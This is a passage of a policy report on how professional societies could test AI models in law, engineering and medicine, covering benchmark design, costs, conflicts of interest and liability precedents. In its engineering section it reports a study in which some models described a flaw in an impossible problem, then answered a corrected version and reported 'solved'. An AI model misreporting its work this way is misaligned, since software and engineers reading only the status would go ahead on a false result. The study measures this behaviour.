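Several Stanford researchers have since tried to explain why there is so little evidence of this kind. In *There is no free benchmark*, published in *PNAS* in July, Guha, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call legal AI "illegible", meaning that there is little public information about how well the commonly used systems perform. This is a separate problem from explaining what happens inside a model. Doctors can use a drug without fully understanding how it works if trials have shown what it does, and a legal AI tool could be legible in the same way.

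The researchers give several reasons for the shortage. Vendors often sell only to institutions, which excludes academics. Few law firms have staff who can judge a vendor's claims, whereas hospitals have large IT departments. Lawyers have to grade most answers by hand, which is expensive. The profession also has little tradition of measuring results and tends instead to count the hours spent on a piece of work.

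More testing won't necessarily help, because whoever designs a benchmark makes six decisions, and each can distort the result.

| Decision | How it can mislead |
|---|---|
| Task | A test of summarising alone hides a tool's errors in research |
| Cases | Paxton AI advertised accuracy of over 94% on a data set so easy that very simple software gets nearly everything right |
| Procedure | Google's Gemini beat GPT-4 on a general knowledge test with an unusual prompting method, but lost when both had the same conditions |
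| Measurements | A good average can hide failures on the cases that matter most |
| Systems | Chatbot Arena, a public ranking, let some companies try out many versions privately and publish only the best |
| Disclosure | Models can train on public cases, while outsiders can't check secret ones |

Guha and colleagues then ask who could make these decisions well, and find a serious problem with every candidate. Vendors have money and technical skill, but they want to sell their products. Law firms know how lawyers use the tools, but a firm that discovers a better one has good reason not to tell its competitors. Academics have no product to sell, but they lack money and access, and journals rarely reward them for running an old benchmark on new models. Public bodies could choose tasks for the whole profession and test the whole market, but they lack technical staff.

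The paper therefore recommends a different arrangement for each budget, with roughly ten times less money at each step down.

- With a large budget, one independent institution does everything itself and repeats the test regularly. The example is the US standards agency NIST, which has tested face recognition since 1994 and keeps its test images private.
- With a medium budget, a consortium divides the work. Public bodies help to choose the tasks, academics design the test, law firms provide money and lawyers, and developers give technical support. The firms may want tasks that suit their own practice, and they may insist on seeing the results before anyone else.
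- With a small budget, a funder pays for a few narrow tests. The researchers would start with tools for people who can't afford a lawyer, because those users have the least ability to check the answers.

This scheme counts bar associations, along with state supreme courts, as public bodies. In a consortium, bar associations could help decide what to test and could give lawyers who grade answers credit towards their compulsory continuing education. Offering credit is practical, given how much of lawyers' time JudgmentBench took.

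The argument is weakened by its reliance on an analysis of incentives, with no new data. It lists difficulty in judging legal quality as a weakness of public bodies, an odd criticism of bar associations, whose members are lawyers. Some of it is also out of date. The paper, submitted in May 2025, describes a complete lack of public benchmarks for work such as drafting briefs and redlining contracts. Harvey's release has since filled part of that gap, though a vendor is in charge. Vals AI's work with law firms already resembles the medium-budget model, except that no bar association took a leading role in choosing the tasks.

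Some of the researchers have interests of their own. Two also worked on the 2024 Stanford study, one advises companies that work on language models, and Guha has consulted for Casetext, a legal AI company that Thomson Reuters later bought.

### What makes law hard to test

Correct answers depend on location more in law than in medicine. Guha and colleagues point out that US eviction rules can vary by county and change from year to year. Testing each of the country's more than 3,000 counties with 299 cases, the minimum for ruling out serious errors in 1% of answers, would take about 900,000 cases a year. A bar association would have to compromise, for example by testing state law thoroughly and adding a sample of local rules. It would also need to check for answers that are correct only in another jurisdiction. Williams quotes a New York judge who calls this "jurisdictional slippage" and sees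 it as a major problem in AI-generated filings.

Lawyers also disagree about what a good answer is. There is no accepted measure of a good contract, and a brief that persuades one judge may not persuade another. Williams suggests that a test allow several standards, so that a group of patent lawyers, for example, could maintain its own reference answers. A bar association could also make its test narrow but hard to dispute by limiting it to points on which lawyers agree, such as whether a case exists and whether a later court has overruled it.

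Confidentiality also makes testing difficult. Legal privilege generally prevents lawyers from sharing their clients' files, and even vendors often can't see what their customers ask. Williams proposes software that a firm could run on its own documents. The firm would report only the scores and details such as the task, jurisdiction and version of the tool. It would still have to work out the right answers itself, which is most of the cost.

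Document review in large lawsuits has solved these problems. Software sorts millions of documents into relevant and irrelevant ones, and American courts have accepted its use for more than a decade. The set of documents is fixed, so lawyers can label a sample by hand and use it to calculate recall, the share of the relevant documents that the software found, and precision, the share of its selections that were relevant. If 1,000 documents are relevant and the software selects 1,200, including 900 of the relevant ones, recall is 90% and precision is 75%. A legal memo has no fixed set of things to find, so there is no obvious total from which to calculate what it missed.

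### People without lawyers

Most legal benchmarks assume that a lawyer has prepared the question. Lou and Shin (2026) argue in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* that this makes the scores an upper limit on how well a model will serve people who represent themselves. In about three-quarters of civil cases in US state courts, at least one side has no lawyer. People without a lawyer may bury the key fact in a long story, leave it out because they don't know it matters, or start from a mistaken idea of the law.

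In a small experiment, Lou and Shin tested models on altered versions of 100 multiple-choice questions from LEXam, a benchmark based on law school exams. In some versions, they added typing errors to every second, third or fourth word. In others, they put sentences about beautiful scenery around the question or scattered them through it. Accuracy generally fell, and the models' ranking changed.

The experiment is weak evidence about current models. It used three small, older OpenAI models, and a score on 100 questions has a margin of error of up to 10 points, so some of the changes in ranking may be chance. It also tested questions with a mistake in every second word, and few people make that many. Missing facts, which the experiment didn't test, are probably a harder problem. Lou and Shin cite a 2025 study in which, 41% of the time, models filled in a detail the user had left out without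 saying so. A tenant who doesn't mention that the landlord gave notice only by text message could get a confident answer that doesn't fit their case.

An older study they describe suggests a better test. Researchers gave laypeople and lawyers the same facts and had them write claims for a mock online court, and retired judges rated the claims without knowing who had written them. A bar association could brief volunteers on a tenancy dispute in the same way and let them ask a chatbot for help in their own words. Lawyers would check whether the chatbot had asked for missing facts and whether the volunteers knew what to do next, including when to see a lawyer. The test would also need a group of volunteers without the chatbot, since many people with such disputes would otherwise have no help.

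## Engineering: codes with legal force and the state of AI testing

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) has about a century of experience certifying products, while bar associations have little. ASME publishes the Boiler and Pressure Vessel Code, which sets rules for building boilers and other containers that hold gas or liquid under pressure. Most American states have written the code into law, which gives it far more weight than any badge for AI.

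### How the boiler code works

Thousands of boilers exploded in the United States and Europe during the 19th century, according to ASME. The society began planning its boiler code in 1911 and issued it in 1914. ASME reports that 100 countries now use it.

LRQA, an inspection company, describes how a vessel gets its stamp. The whole process has five steps, counting writing the rules and adopting them into law.

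1. ASME's volunteer committees write the rules and answer questions about what they mean.
2. ASME approves a manufacturer to do the work, with the involvement of an inspection agency.
3. An authorised inspector checks the vessel during manufacture and countersigns the manufacturer's report on it.
4. The manufacturer puts ASME's stamp on the nameplate.
5. States that have adopted the code require the stamp by law, much as Congress made mammography accreditation compulsory.

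The inspectors don't work for ASME. Under the code text that the Wisconsin Legislature publishes with the state's rules, they must have passed a written examination and must work for a state, a city, a Canadian province or an insurance company that covers boilers. An insurer has good reason to be strict because it pays if the boiler explodes. A professional society could similarly write the standard for AI testing and accredit outside laboratories to apply it.

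However, ASME doesn't control what the law requires. Tennessee requires every ASME stamp and Wyoming only four, according to the National Board (2024), an organisation of boiler inspectors. The National Board's entry for Alabama lists the code's 2017 edition, which ASME has since revised. Such a delay may do little harm for steel boilers, but a law that named one edition of an AI standard could soon require tests designed for models that nobody uses any more.

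A pressure vessel is also unusually easy to certify. Its designer states the highest pressure and temperature it must withstand, so its intended use is clear. An inspector can examine welds during construction, before they are hidden. Before the vessel goes into use, the manufacturer can fill it with water and raise the pressure above the working limit. After that, it changes only through wear, damage or repair, and many states require a separate stamp for repairs.

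A general-purpose model has no stated limits of this kind, and outsiders rarely see how its developer made it. The closest AI equivalent to a boiler would be a tool that runs on a frozen version of a model, sizes steel beams to one named code and rejects any other request.

### The Hydrolevel case

The code's influence also gave companies a reason to abuse it. The U.S. Supreme Court's *American Soc'y of Mechanical Eng'rs v. Hydrolevel Corp.* (1982) describes one such case. The code required heating boilers to have a device that cuts off the fuel when the water falls to the lowest visible part of the gauge glass. McDonnell & Miller had dominated the market for these devices for decades when Hydrolevel introduced one with a time delay. In early 1971, Hydrolevel won over an important customer, Brooklyn Union Gas.

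John James, a vice president of McDonnell & Miller, was also vice chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. James and the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin, helped draft a letter asking ASME whether a device with a time delay met the code, and worded it to get a negative answer. ASME passed the letter to Hardin, who wrote the reply. He treated the reply as an "unofficial communication", which meant he did not have to consult the rest of the subcommittee. An ASME employee signed it and sent it on ASME's stationery without checking it.

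The reply in effect declared Hydrolevel's product unsafe. Its reasoning was wrong, because a delay does no harm if the device sits high enough to cut off the fuel in time. McDonnell & Miller's salesmen then told customers that the product failed the code. After Hydrolevel complained, ASME wrote that the code did not prohibit time delays, but added a warning that James had suggested. Customers remained wary. ASME later investigated and cleared its officials without discovering that James had helped write the original letter. Hydrolevel eventually sold all its assets, except the lawsuit, for salvage value.

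The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the judgment against ASME by six votes to three. Five justices held that a society is liable under competition law for what its volunteers do with "apparent authority", meaning that outsiders would reasonably believe the volunteers were acting for the society. ASME was liable even though it had gained nothing from the scheme. The majority also rejected a rule that would make a society liable only for conduct it had approved, because a society could then avoid liability by supervising its volunteers as little as possible. Chief Justice Burger agreed with the result on the narrower ground that the jury had found that ASME had approved the conduct.

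The dissenters pointed out that ASME received 20,000 to 30,000 questions a year about this code alone, and that one fraudulent answer had exposed it to triple damages. The case later settled for $4.75 million.

A society that rates AI models could easily end up in ASME's position. An engineer at one AI company might sit on the committee that writes the test when a hospital or design firm asks whether a competitor's model meets the standard. The competitor could lose a contract because of an informal email from that engineer. Requiring volunteers to disclose their interests wouldn't be enough, since ASME presumably knew where James worked. The society should exclude volunteers from decisions about products made by their employer or its competitors, and have a second person check the substance of every reply, including unofficial ones.

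The case isn't a reason to avoid publishing bad scores, because the Court said it was not dealing with a good-faith interpretation reasonably supported by safety considerations. Negligence claims are a separate risk.

ASME now has a commercial interest in AI. PHCPPros' *Articul8 AI and ASME Announce Industry-First Domain-Specific GenAI Model for Engineering Standards* reports that in July 2026 ASME announced a model, built with the company Articul8, for searching and using its roughly 600 codes and standards. ASME is the best authority on whether ChatGPT answers questions about those codes correctly, but if it published a test of those answers, it would be rating a competitor to its own model.

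### What engineering bodies do about AI

IEEE, the international body for electrical and electronics engineers, already certifies AI products through its CertifAIEd programme, assessing them on transparency, accountability, bias and privacy. The programme's first real-world trial covered software that sorts a Viennese energy supplier's emails into about 15 categories, according to an IEEE article by a data scientist at the company involved.

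Five experts first rated how likely the software was to undermine each of 26 ethical values. They decided that accountability mattered most, and the company then had to supply evidence on 43 criteria, which filled 150 pages. Some criteria were technical, such as whether the company had analysed the software's errors. But the experts judged evidence the company supplied, and nothing in the account suggests that they ran the software on emails of their own, so a chatbot could pass a similar review and still be bad at sizing beams.

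IEEE also has a less demanding mark, "assessed with IEEE CertifAIEd". A company pays $499 a year for a listing, or $2,999 to upgrade to full certification. IEEE states that these assessments do not meet the requirements for certification, but buyers may not notice the difference because both marks use the same brand name.

IEEE also writes standards on how to test models. It has approved one for evaluating large deep learning models (IEEE, 2025). It also authorised a project in 2023 to write a *Standard for Large Language Model Evaluation*, and has since authorised another on models that handle both images and text (IEEE, 2026). These standards could help a society design its test, but they contain methods rather than results for particular models.

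ASME has long experience checking simulations. Its *Verification, Validation and Uncertainty Quantification (VVUQ)* distinguishes verification, which tests whether a simulation matches its mathematical description, from validation, which tests whether it accurately represents the real application. One of ASME's nine subcommittees in this area works on machine learning, but ASME (2026) lists no published standards on that subject.

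Under an existing standard for medical devices, the evidence for a simulation should depend on how heavily a decision relies on it and how bad a wrong decision would be. This principle is also useful for AI. A chatbot that suggests a bolt size for an engineer to check would need less evidence than one that sends drawings straight to a steel fabricator.

ASME also has a position statement on AI, which covers accountability and disclosure when people use AI to produce content for the society. The Institution of Structural Engineers gives its members advice and a list of questions but leaves evaluation to their firms. None of these programmes tests general-purpose models on engineering work.

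### Half marks on realistic projects

Companies and universities do run such tests. The most realistic recent one comes from Google. *PLE* (Han, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 frontier models on 85 jobs in electrical, civil, structural and mechanical engineering. Each job came with a project folder of, on average, 61 files, such as drawings, spreadsheets and emails.

In one job, the model has to check a cost estimate against the drainage plans before it goes to a broker, find the wrong quantities, correct the total and write a memo. A rubric gives 10 points for the right subtotal and 1 point for presentation. In another job, the model routes cables, pipes and sprinklers above 128 equipment cabinets, and software checks for collisions and measures the length of the routes.

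Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest average score, 50.6%. Models get partial credit, and a design that earns half the points could be almost finished or dangerous, so the score doesn't show how many designs were fit to build. The test may also underestimate how well models do on ordinary work, because 41 of the jobs were repeatedly redesigned until an AI agent could no longer do them easily. Engineers wrote the briefs for these jobs, and another agent running on the same model (Claude Opus 5) built the tasks. The other 44 jobs share 12 project folders, so they provide less information than 44 separate projects would.

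Simpler tests become outdated quickly. The 47 simulator-scored design problems in *Frontier-Eng* (2026) were difficult for all eight models that its researchers tried in April. By October, Han and colleagues reported that the best agent beat the baseline on 46 of them (97.9%). *Automating Structural Analysis Across Multiple Software Platforms Using Large Language Models* (2026), also from April, tested models on writing scripts for three structural analysis programs, with ten tries at each problem. GPT-5.2 failed every problem in the two commercial programs, but OpenAI has since released much stronger models.

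Newer tests check more than whether a script runs. *EngiWorld* (2026) tests seven frontier models in professional engineering software, where they read drawings and use several programs together. *SimuVerity* (2026) contains 101 tasks in ten fields and runs each simulation that a model builds under several scenarios, so it can catch simulations that resemble the reference solution but perform badly.

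Long projects are hard partly because small errors accumulate. According to *A Novel Multi-Agent Architecture to Reduce Hallucinations of Large Language Models* (2026), a realistic structural model often takes hundreds to thousands of steps to build. If each of 1,000 steps has a 0.1% chance of an error, and errors go uncorrected, the chance of finishing with an error-free model is about 37% (0.999^1000).

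### Checking a steel beam

Engineering has a large advantage over medicine and law here because software can check many of the answers. For example, suppose the steel beam from the start of this report spans 6 metres between two supports and carries 20 kilonewtons per metre, including safety factors. The steel has a strength of 275 newtons per square millimetre, and the beam's section modulus, which measures how well its shape resists bending, is 393,000 cubic millimetres.

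> bending moment = load × span² ÷ 8 = 20 × 6² ÷ 8 = 90 kNm
>
> bending capacity = strength × section modulus = 275 × 393,000 = 108 million Nmm = 108 kNm

The beam uses 83% of its bending capacity, so it passes the bending check. A full design would also check shear, deflection and sideways buckling. A short program can confirm the result, while most of a model's medical or legal answers need a specialist's opinion. It can also generate hundreds of new questions with different spans and loads, so it matters less if old ones leak. But 299 versions of this question wouldn't count as 299 independent cases.

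Suppose the client plans to put a cooling unit on the roof and nobody has mentioned it. If the unit adds 20 kilonewtons at the middle of the beam, the bending moment rises by 20 × 6 ÷ 4 = 30 kNm to 120 kNm, which is 111% of capacity. The first calculation contains no mistake, and software that repeated it from the same inputs would approve the beam. In ASME's terms, the answer passes verification but fails validation. The same can happen with a foundation if the soil is weaker than the designer assumed.

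### When the problem itself is wrong

Models also need to detect when the information they receive can't be right. In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*, Yang and Wang (2026) tested this with 30 pairs of mechanics problems. Each pair had a valid problem and a version made impossible by changing a single value or assumption. Two independent methods had to agree on every numerical answer to within one part in a million. The models had to report "solved" or "cannot solve", and the initial prompts contained no warning about flaws.

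One problem concerns a beam resting on ground that can push it up but can't pull it down. The loads lift its left end by 3.49 mm. In the impossible version, a gauge shows the same end has moved down by 2.84 mm. GPT-6 Astra pointed out the contradiction and reported "cannot solve". Claude Fable 5.1 pointed it out too, but then ignored the gauge, answered the corrected problem and reported "solved". Claude Sonnet 5, an older model, took the reading as proof that the end had stayed down.

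Fable 5.1 was not the only model to do this. Across three fairly recent Claude models, 12 of 90 replies failed to reject an impossible problem, and in 11 of those the model described the flaw and solved a corrected version. An engineer who read the whole reply would probably notice the warning, but design software that read only the status would continue.

Models that were good at solving valid problems didn't always reject impossible ones. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 19 of 25 separate valid problems but rejected only 7 of the 30 impossible ones, while GPT-5.5 solved 16 and rejected 28. A benchmark with only valid problems would have ranked Opus 4.8 higher. In a retest of four models, Yang and Wang replaced the option "cannot solve" with "flawed" and asked the models to explain the defect. Three then rejected significantly more impossible problems, but three also solved fewer valid ones.

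Three models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, rejected all 30 flawed problems. By the rule of three, that result is still consistent with a miss rate of up to 10% for such flaws, and the problems came from only five families.

Even a perfect score on this test wouldn't show that a model could handle the cooling unit case, because the question contains no contradiction that would reveal the missing load. The model would have to ask what else the roof will carry. A structural engineering institute could test this by taking finished projects, removing a fact that a competent engineer would ask about, and giving models points for asking about it. Software could still check the calculations, and the institute's specialists would only need to decide which questions a model should have asked.

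## Staff, money, independence and liability

A structural engineering institute that built such a test would need specialists to write the cases, software engineers to run them, and money to pay both. The larger societies are far richer than the organisations that specialise in evaluating frontier models, but the societies hired most of their staff for other work.

### How societies compare with a dedicated evaluator

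METR, a nonprofit, studies the most advanced AI agents to find out whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. Its website lists 25 technical staff, and ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research* summarises its 2024 tax return. The table compares METR with four medical societies. The figures for the American Medical Association (AMA) come from its *2025 Annual Report*, and those for the American College of Radiology (ACR) come from Association Insight's directory entry, *American College of Radiology*. ProPublica also gives figures for the Radiological Society of North America and, in *American Roentgen Ray Society*, for a much smaller radiology society.

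| Organisation | Year | Income | Spending | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American Medical Association | 2025 | $536.4 million | $463.8 million | 1,316 |
| American College of Radiology | 2023 | $136.8 million | $130.0 million | 490 |
| Radiological Society of North America | 2024 | $64.7 million | $64.4 million | – |
| American Roentgen Ray Society | 2024 | $10.9 million | $9.5 million | – |
| METR | 2024 | $13.6 million | $8.2 million | 25 technical staff (2026) |

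Even the small society's budget was about as large as METR's, although METR has since hired more people, according to its *June 2026 progress report* (2026).

The staff totals don't show how many people could run a model evaluation. The AMA's total, for example, includes people who lobby, publish journals and sell billing codes. At ACR, "data science and informatics" brought in $76,751 in 2023, or 0.06% of its income. That figure is weak evidence of how much effort ACR puts into AI, because it measures income rather than spending and predates both of ACR's AI programmes for hospitals, ARCH-AI and Assess-AI. By the end of 2025, 29 organisations had joined ARCH-AI and 24 facilities had joined Assess-AI, according to ACR's *Impact Report 2025*.

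### What a test would cost

Suppose a society tests five models on 300 cases, and three specialists rate each answer at five minutes a rating.

> 300 cases × 5 models × 3 raters × 5 minutes = 22,500 minutes = 375 hours
>
> 375 hours × $200 an hour = $75,000

These assumptions roughly match how fast the lawyers in JudgmentBench worked with rubrics and what their time was worth. Four rounds a year would cost $300,000. That is less than 0.1% of the AMA's annual spending and 0.2% of ACR's, but about 3% of the American Roentgen Ray Society's.

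Ratings are only part of the cost. If each case takes a specialist two hours to write and check, 300 cases cost $120,000. Replacing a quarter of them in each of the three later rounds adds $90,000. Two software engineers, at an assumed $200,000 each including overheads, bring the first year's total to $910,000, or almost 10% of the small society's spending. Model usage fees are minor by comparison, since each round needs only 1,500 answers.

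The society could reduce the cost of the ratings in several ways.

| Design | Expert hours per round | Cost per round | Cost in the first year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 cases, three ratings per answer | 375 | $75,000 | $300,000 |
| Third rating only when the first two disagree (assumed 25% of answers) | 281 | $56,250 | $225,000 |
| 100 cases, three ratings per answer | 125 | $25,000 | $100,000 |
| Specialists rate everything in round one, then a model grader takes over and they recheck a fifth | 375, then 75 | $75,000, then $15,000 | $120,000 |

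Using fewer cases is the worst of these ways to save money. If a model makes no serious errors on 100 cases, the society can rule out a serious error rate above about 3%, compared with about 1% for 300 cases. Using the model grader saves almost as much money and keeps all the cases, but it is suitable only if its grades match the specialists' closely enough in the first round. If the society changes graders, it has to pay for that check again.

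Volunteers could also do the rating. ACR has more than 2,000 of them, so the 1,500 hours of rating needed each year would come to about 45 minutes each. In practice the work would fall on far fewer people, because a breast radiologist, for example, shouldn't rate advice on brain scans.

The largest societies can therefore afford to evaluate AI models. The AMA ended 2025 with reserves of $1.3 billion, about $700 million more than its own rules require. Those rules forbid spending reserves on ongoing operations, but the AMA could use reserves to set up a test and pay for later rounds from its operating surplus, which was $68.7 million that year.

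### Fees and content licences

A smaller society might ask AI companies for the money. APA Labs already charges the makers of the products it assesses, and as of July 2026 no applicant had ultimately failed to get a badge.

Fees don't always make an assessor lenient. Just over half of ACR's 2023 income came from quality and safety programmes, which include accreditation. ACR now accredits more than 38,000 entities, so even if all of that income came from accreditation, it would average less than $1,900 for each. ACR would lose little income by failing one of them. A society that charged five AI developers equally would lose a fifth of its fees if one of them left after a bad result.

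Content licences create a less visible conflict of interest, because the money goes to the publishing department rather than to the testers. In 2025 OpenEvidence announced agreements to use articles from the AMA's JAMA Network and the *New England Journal of Medicine*. If the AMA compared OpenEvidence with ChatGPT, it would be rating a business partner against that partner's competitor. ASME would have a similar problem because it built an engineering model with Articul8.

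The AMA's journals are a small part of its business, however. After direct costs, publishing contributed $0.4 million in 2025, while books and digital content contributed $267.5 million. Much of that $267.5 million comes from the procedure codes that American doctors use for billing, which the AMA owns and licenses to software companies. Any company whose AI suggests billing codes is a likely customer.

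Developers may also help write the standards. Under a policy adopted in June 2026, the AMA will work with specialty societies, regulators, AI developers and others to set standards for evaluating and validating AI tools that support clinical decisions. It makes sense to consult developers, because they know things about their models that nobody else does, but the *Hydrolevel* case is a good reason not to let them vote on the pass mark.

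### The profession's interest in not being replaced

Fees and licences could make a society too generous to AI, while its members' fear of losing work could make it too harsh. Medical societies often oppose letting other professions do doctors' work. The AMA reports that in 2025 it and its partners blocked more than 95 bills that would have expanded what physician assistants, pharmacists, optometrists and others may do. ACR says it stopped such legislation in 21 states. Both describe this as protecting patients, which may often be true, but the campaigns also protect doctors' incomes.

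The AMA takes a similar position on AI, insisting in its August 2026 framework that doctors remain central to patient care (Owens, 2026, *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*).

Around the start of October 2026, the AMA and five national specialty societies issued a joint statement, *Statement from leading physician organizations on the role of augmented intelligence* (ACP, 2026). The five societies represent family physicians, paediatricians, obstetricians and gynaecologists, internists (the ACP) and surgeons. The six organisations said claims that AI is inherently better informed than physicians "diminish physician expertise and risk undermining patients' trust". They also said that AI has tremendous potential, that physicians evaluate patients in context and take responsibility for their care, and that pitting AI against physicians doesn't help.

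The statement named nobody, but it came a day after the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., told a summit that AI could give a second opinion "much better informed than any doctor in the country" (Littrell, 2026, *Six physician groups push back on claims that AI is better informed*). Kennedy also said that OpenAI's Sam Altman had told him it would now be malpractice to diagnose or prescribe without checking AI. OpenAI was one of the summit's sponsors.

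Earlier in September, *JAMA* had published a case against the groups' position by Ezekiel Emanuel, a bioethicist, and Vinod Khosla, a venture capitalist whose firm invested early in OpenAI. They concluded that AI alone is likely to be better than physicians at the cognitive parts of medicine, whether or not the physicians use AI. John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, objected that some of the studies they relied on were simulations rather than blinded experiments.

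That objection is fair, and the way to resolve it is to run blinded experiments in which physicians and models handle the same cases. The six groups have the members and money to organise them. But if the physicians did better, critics could cite the statement as a sign that the organisers had made up their minds beforehand.

### The Sunbeam deal

A badly planned endorsement has already proved expensive for the AMA. In August 1997 it signed an exclusive five-year contract to put its seal on Sunbeam products such as blood-pressure monitors and heating pads in return for royalties, according to Time's *The AMA Seal of Approval*. The AMA hadn't tested the products, and Time's *AMA May Kill Endorsement Deal* put the expected royalties in the millions. Some years earlier, the American Heart Association had abandoned a more ambitious endorsement plan because it was too controversial.

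After public criticism, the AMA backed out of its deal with Sunbeam. Its leaders said that approving the deal "was an error" and apologised for creating doubt about their motives, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AMA Pulling the Plug on Deal With Sunbeam*. CNN's *Sunbeam sues AMA* (1997) reported that Sunbeam sued that September.

The AMA settled the following summer for about $10 million ($7.9 million in damages and $2 million in expenses), according to California Healthline's *AMA: Settles Sunbeam Suit For $10 Million*. In 1997 the AMA had run an operating loss of $1.7 million. California Healthline also reported that the AMA's president-elect said neither the board nor the committees that review such projects had ever authorised the contract.

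In December 1997 the AMA's House of Delegates banned endorsements of products the AMA doesn't produce, according to Newton in *Doctors Vote To Ban Ama Endorsements*. The delegates also adopted 12 principles meant to prevent a repeat. A ban like that would stop the AMA from putting its seal on ChatGPT, but not from publishing ChatGPT's test scores.

### Would safeguards be enough?

Disclosure is the most common safeguard, and it partly worked in the Sunbeam case. Criticism ended the deal after newspapers reported the payments, but the AMA had already signed a contract that cost $10 million to get out of. A society should publish the terms of any agreement before signing it. The contract should also let the society withdraw its mark at any time without paying damages.

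A stricter option is to refuse the industry's money. METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies, and it turns down donations from employees of frontier developers. It does use significant free model access from the companies. A society that tests released models could avoid even that by paying the normal price. To replace the industry's money, it could apply to foundations. Granted AI, which compiles tax filings, lists a $1.3 million grant from the Moore Foundation to ACR in 2023 for work on managing AI tools. A grant of that size would pay for more than four years of ratings.

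None of this reduces a profession's interest in keeping its work. Blinding the raters helps, as long as they can't recognise a model's style, but the committee that writes the test isn't blinded. It could choose cases that suit doctors or heavily penalise the mistakes that models usually make. To limit this bias, the society can fix the cases and penalties before testing starts and publish the penalties, so that others can recalculate the scores with different ones. It can also have outsiders, such as patients and nurses, choose some of the cases. If the models do much better on the outsiders' cases than on the committee's, the society should find out why.

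A society could also give its testers the independence that editors of good journals have. The AMA owns *JAMA*, for example, but the journal published Emanuel and Khosla's argument, which the AMA's chief executive then criticised. The society's leaders could appoint the head of testing for a fixed term but would have no power to delay or change a result.

### Can patients sue over a wrong seal?

A patient can sometimes sue a society they have never dealt with. William Snyder contracted HIV from blood platelets he received during heart surgery in 1984. A jury found the American Association of Blood Banks 30% liable for $1.35 million in damages, although it had neither collected nor transfused the blood. In *Snyder v. American Association of Blood Banks* (1996), the New Jersey Supreme Court upheld the association's $405,000 share.

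In January 1983, before a direct test for HIV became available in 1985, an AIDS task force at the Centers for Disease Control recommended indirect tests, such as one for antibodies to hepatitis B, which were common in people at high risk of AIDS. The association opposed this as too costly and likely to waste healthy blood. It called the evidence that blood could transmit AIDS inconclusive. Yet in December 1982, the chairman of its committee on diseases spread by transfusion had written in an internal memo that the "current best guess" was an infectious agent spread by blood.

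The court held that the association owed patients a duty of care. The association had sought the role of setting standards for blood banks, had invited hospitals and patients to rely on those standards, and inspected and accredited the banks. The directors of the blood bank that supplied Snyder's platelets testified that they would have used a screening test if the association had recommended one. The harm was severe and foreseeable, which was enough to support a duty even though the science wasn't settled. The court refused the association the immunity that governments and some charities have. One justice dissented, arguing that the association should be liable only if it had failed to act in good faith.

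Three years later, a California court reached the opposite conclusion about the same association in *N.N.V.*, a case brought by a child infected through a transfusion. Reed Smith (2000), a law firm, explains that the court considered the evidence available at the time, which did not show that the proposed precautions worked reliably. The court also worried that liability would push associations to act before they had enough evidence. Courts in New York and Louisiana had followed *Snyder*, so Reed Smith concludes that an association can't know in advance whether a court will find that it owed a duty.

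Neither case involved a seal on a product, but they suggest what would make a society vulnerable. If its monthly checks showed that a model's rate of dangerous advice had tripled, and it left the seal in place while a committee discussed the problem, that would look uncomfortably like the blood banks' internal memo. A society would be in a better position if it published a dated score with its error rate and withdrew the score promptly if the model got worse. It could also state that the score isn't an endorsement, though this might not help much if its advertising encouraged hospitals to rely on the score.

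A society that does nothing still runs some legal risk, since the blood banks' association lost a lawsuit over a precaution it failed to recommend. The risk is smaller if the society, unlike that association, doesn't dominate the standards for the tools in question.

A popular model could harm many patients in the same way. Twenty damages awards the size of Snyder's would total $8.1 million, most of what the American Roentgen Ray Society spends in a year. A small society should therefore buy insurance before it issues anything that looks like a seal of approval.

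### Who is liable when the AI is wrong?

For now, the doctor is an obvious target for a lawsuit. Richard Anderson, who heads the malpractice insurer The Doctors Company, said on a podcast that a doctor who follows AI advice that departs from the standard of care has violated that standard if the patient is harmed. If the patient does well, there is no lawsuit. Anderson expects this imbalance to slow the adoption of AI, according to Littrell.

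In 2026 the AMA issued a framework for clinical AI liability that calls for clear accountability. Its earlier policy is more specific about who should be liable. It says that developers of autonomous diagnostic or treatment systems must accept liability for the systems' failures, and that anyone who forces doctors to use a tool in a way that stops them from reducing its risks should bear the liability. *AMA updates recommendations for medical AI usage*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reported that the AMA wanted "clearly aligned liability and incentives" for compulsory tools.

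The AMA also opposed part of a 2022 federal proposal on discrimination by clinical algorithms. The final rule requires physicians to make "reasonable efforts" to find and reduce such discrimination. A physician in a small practice can hardly test a frontier model for bias, so a published test by their society could help show that they had made an effort.

These positions give the AMA a stake in the results of any test it runs. A bad score would support its case for holding developers liable. But if the test showed that doctors make half as many errors with a certain model, a patient's lawyer could use that finding against an AMA member who hadn't used it. Anderson expects AI to become the standard of care eventually, and a society's own test could make that happen sooner.

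### Pooling the work

Societies could share the costs that don't depend on the specialty. If four of them shared the two engineers from the earlier example, each would pay $100,000 a year instead of $400,000. The small society would still have to write its own cases, but if it also used a model grader, its first-year total would fall from $910,000 to $430,000, which is less than 5% of its spending.

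| Partner | Example | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consortium | Coalition for Health AI | Members share methods and software | Developers may be members too |
| University | Beth Israel Deaconess, which works with NAMI | Researchers already know how to test models | The team may move on once it has published |
| Contracted laboratory | Dandelion Health, which works with the American Heart Association | No need to hire engineers | The laboratory may want developers as clients |

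In September 2025 the Coalition for Health AI, whose members include hospitals and technology companies, signed a memorandum with the College of American Pathologists (CAP). CAP (2025) lists joint work on standards, education, access to anonymous laboratory data, and ways to measure how well AI performs. Shared methods would save pathologists some effort, but someone still has to test the models and publish the scores. The coalition's own plan for testing laboratories has made no progress. A consortium that includes developers also has conflicts of interest that a society would avoid by paying for the test itself.

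A university is probably the best partner for a first test, since its researchers can help design the cases and check the statistics. But they have less reason to repeat the same test every three months. They may also consult for AI companies, so the society should ask them about conflicts of interest too.

A contracted laboratory makes more sense for repeated testing. The society would choose the cases and the pass mark, and the laboratory would run the models and return the answers for specialists or a model grader to score. The contract should forbid the laboratory from selling services to developers whose models it tests. It should also give the society ownership of the cases, so that it can change laboratories without starting again. But hiring a laboratory wouldn't necessarily protect the society from lawsuits, because the society's name would still be on the result.

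## Connecting with frontier AI safety evaluation

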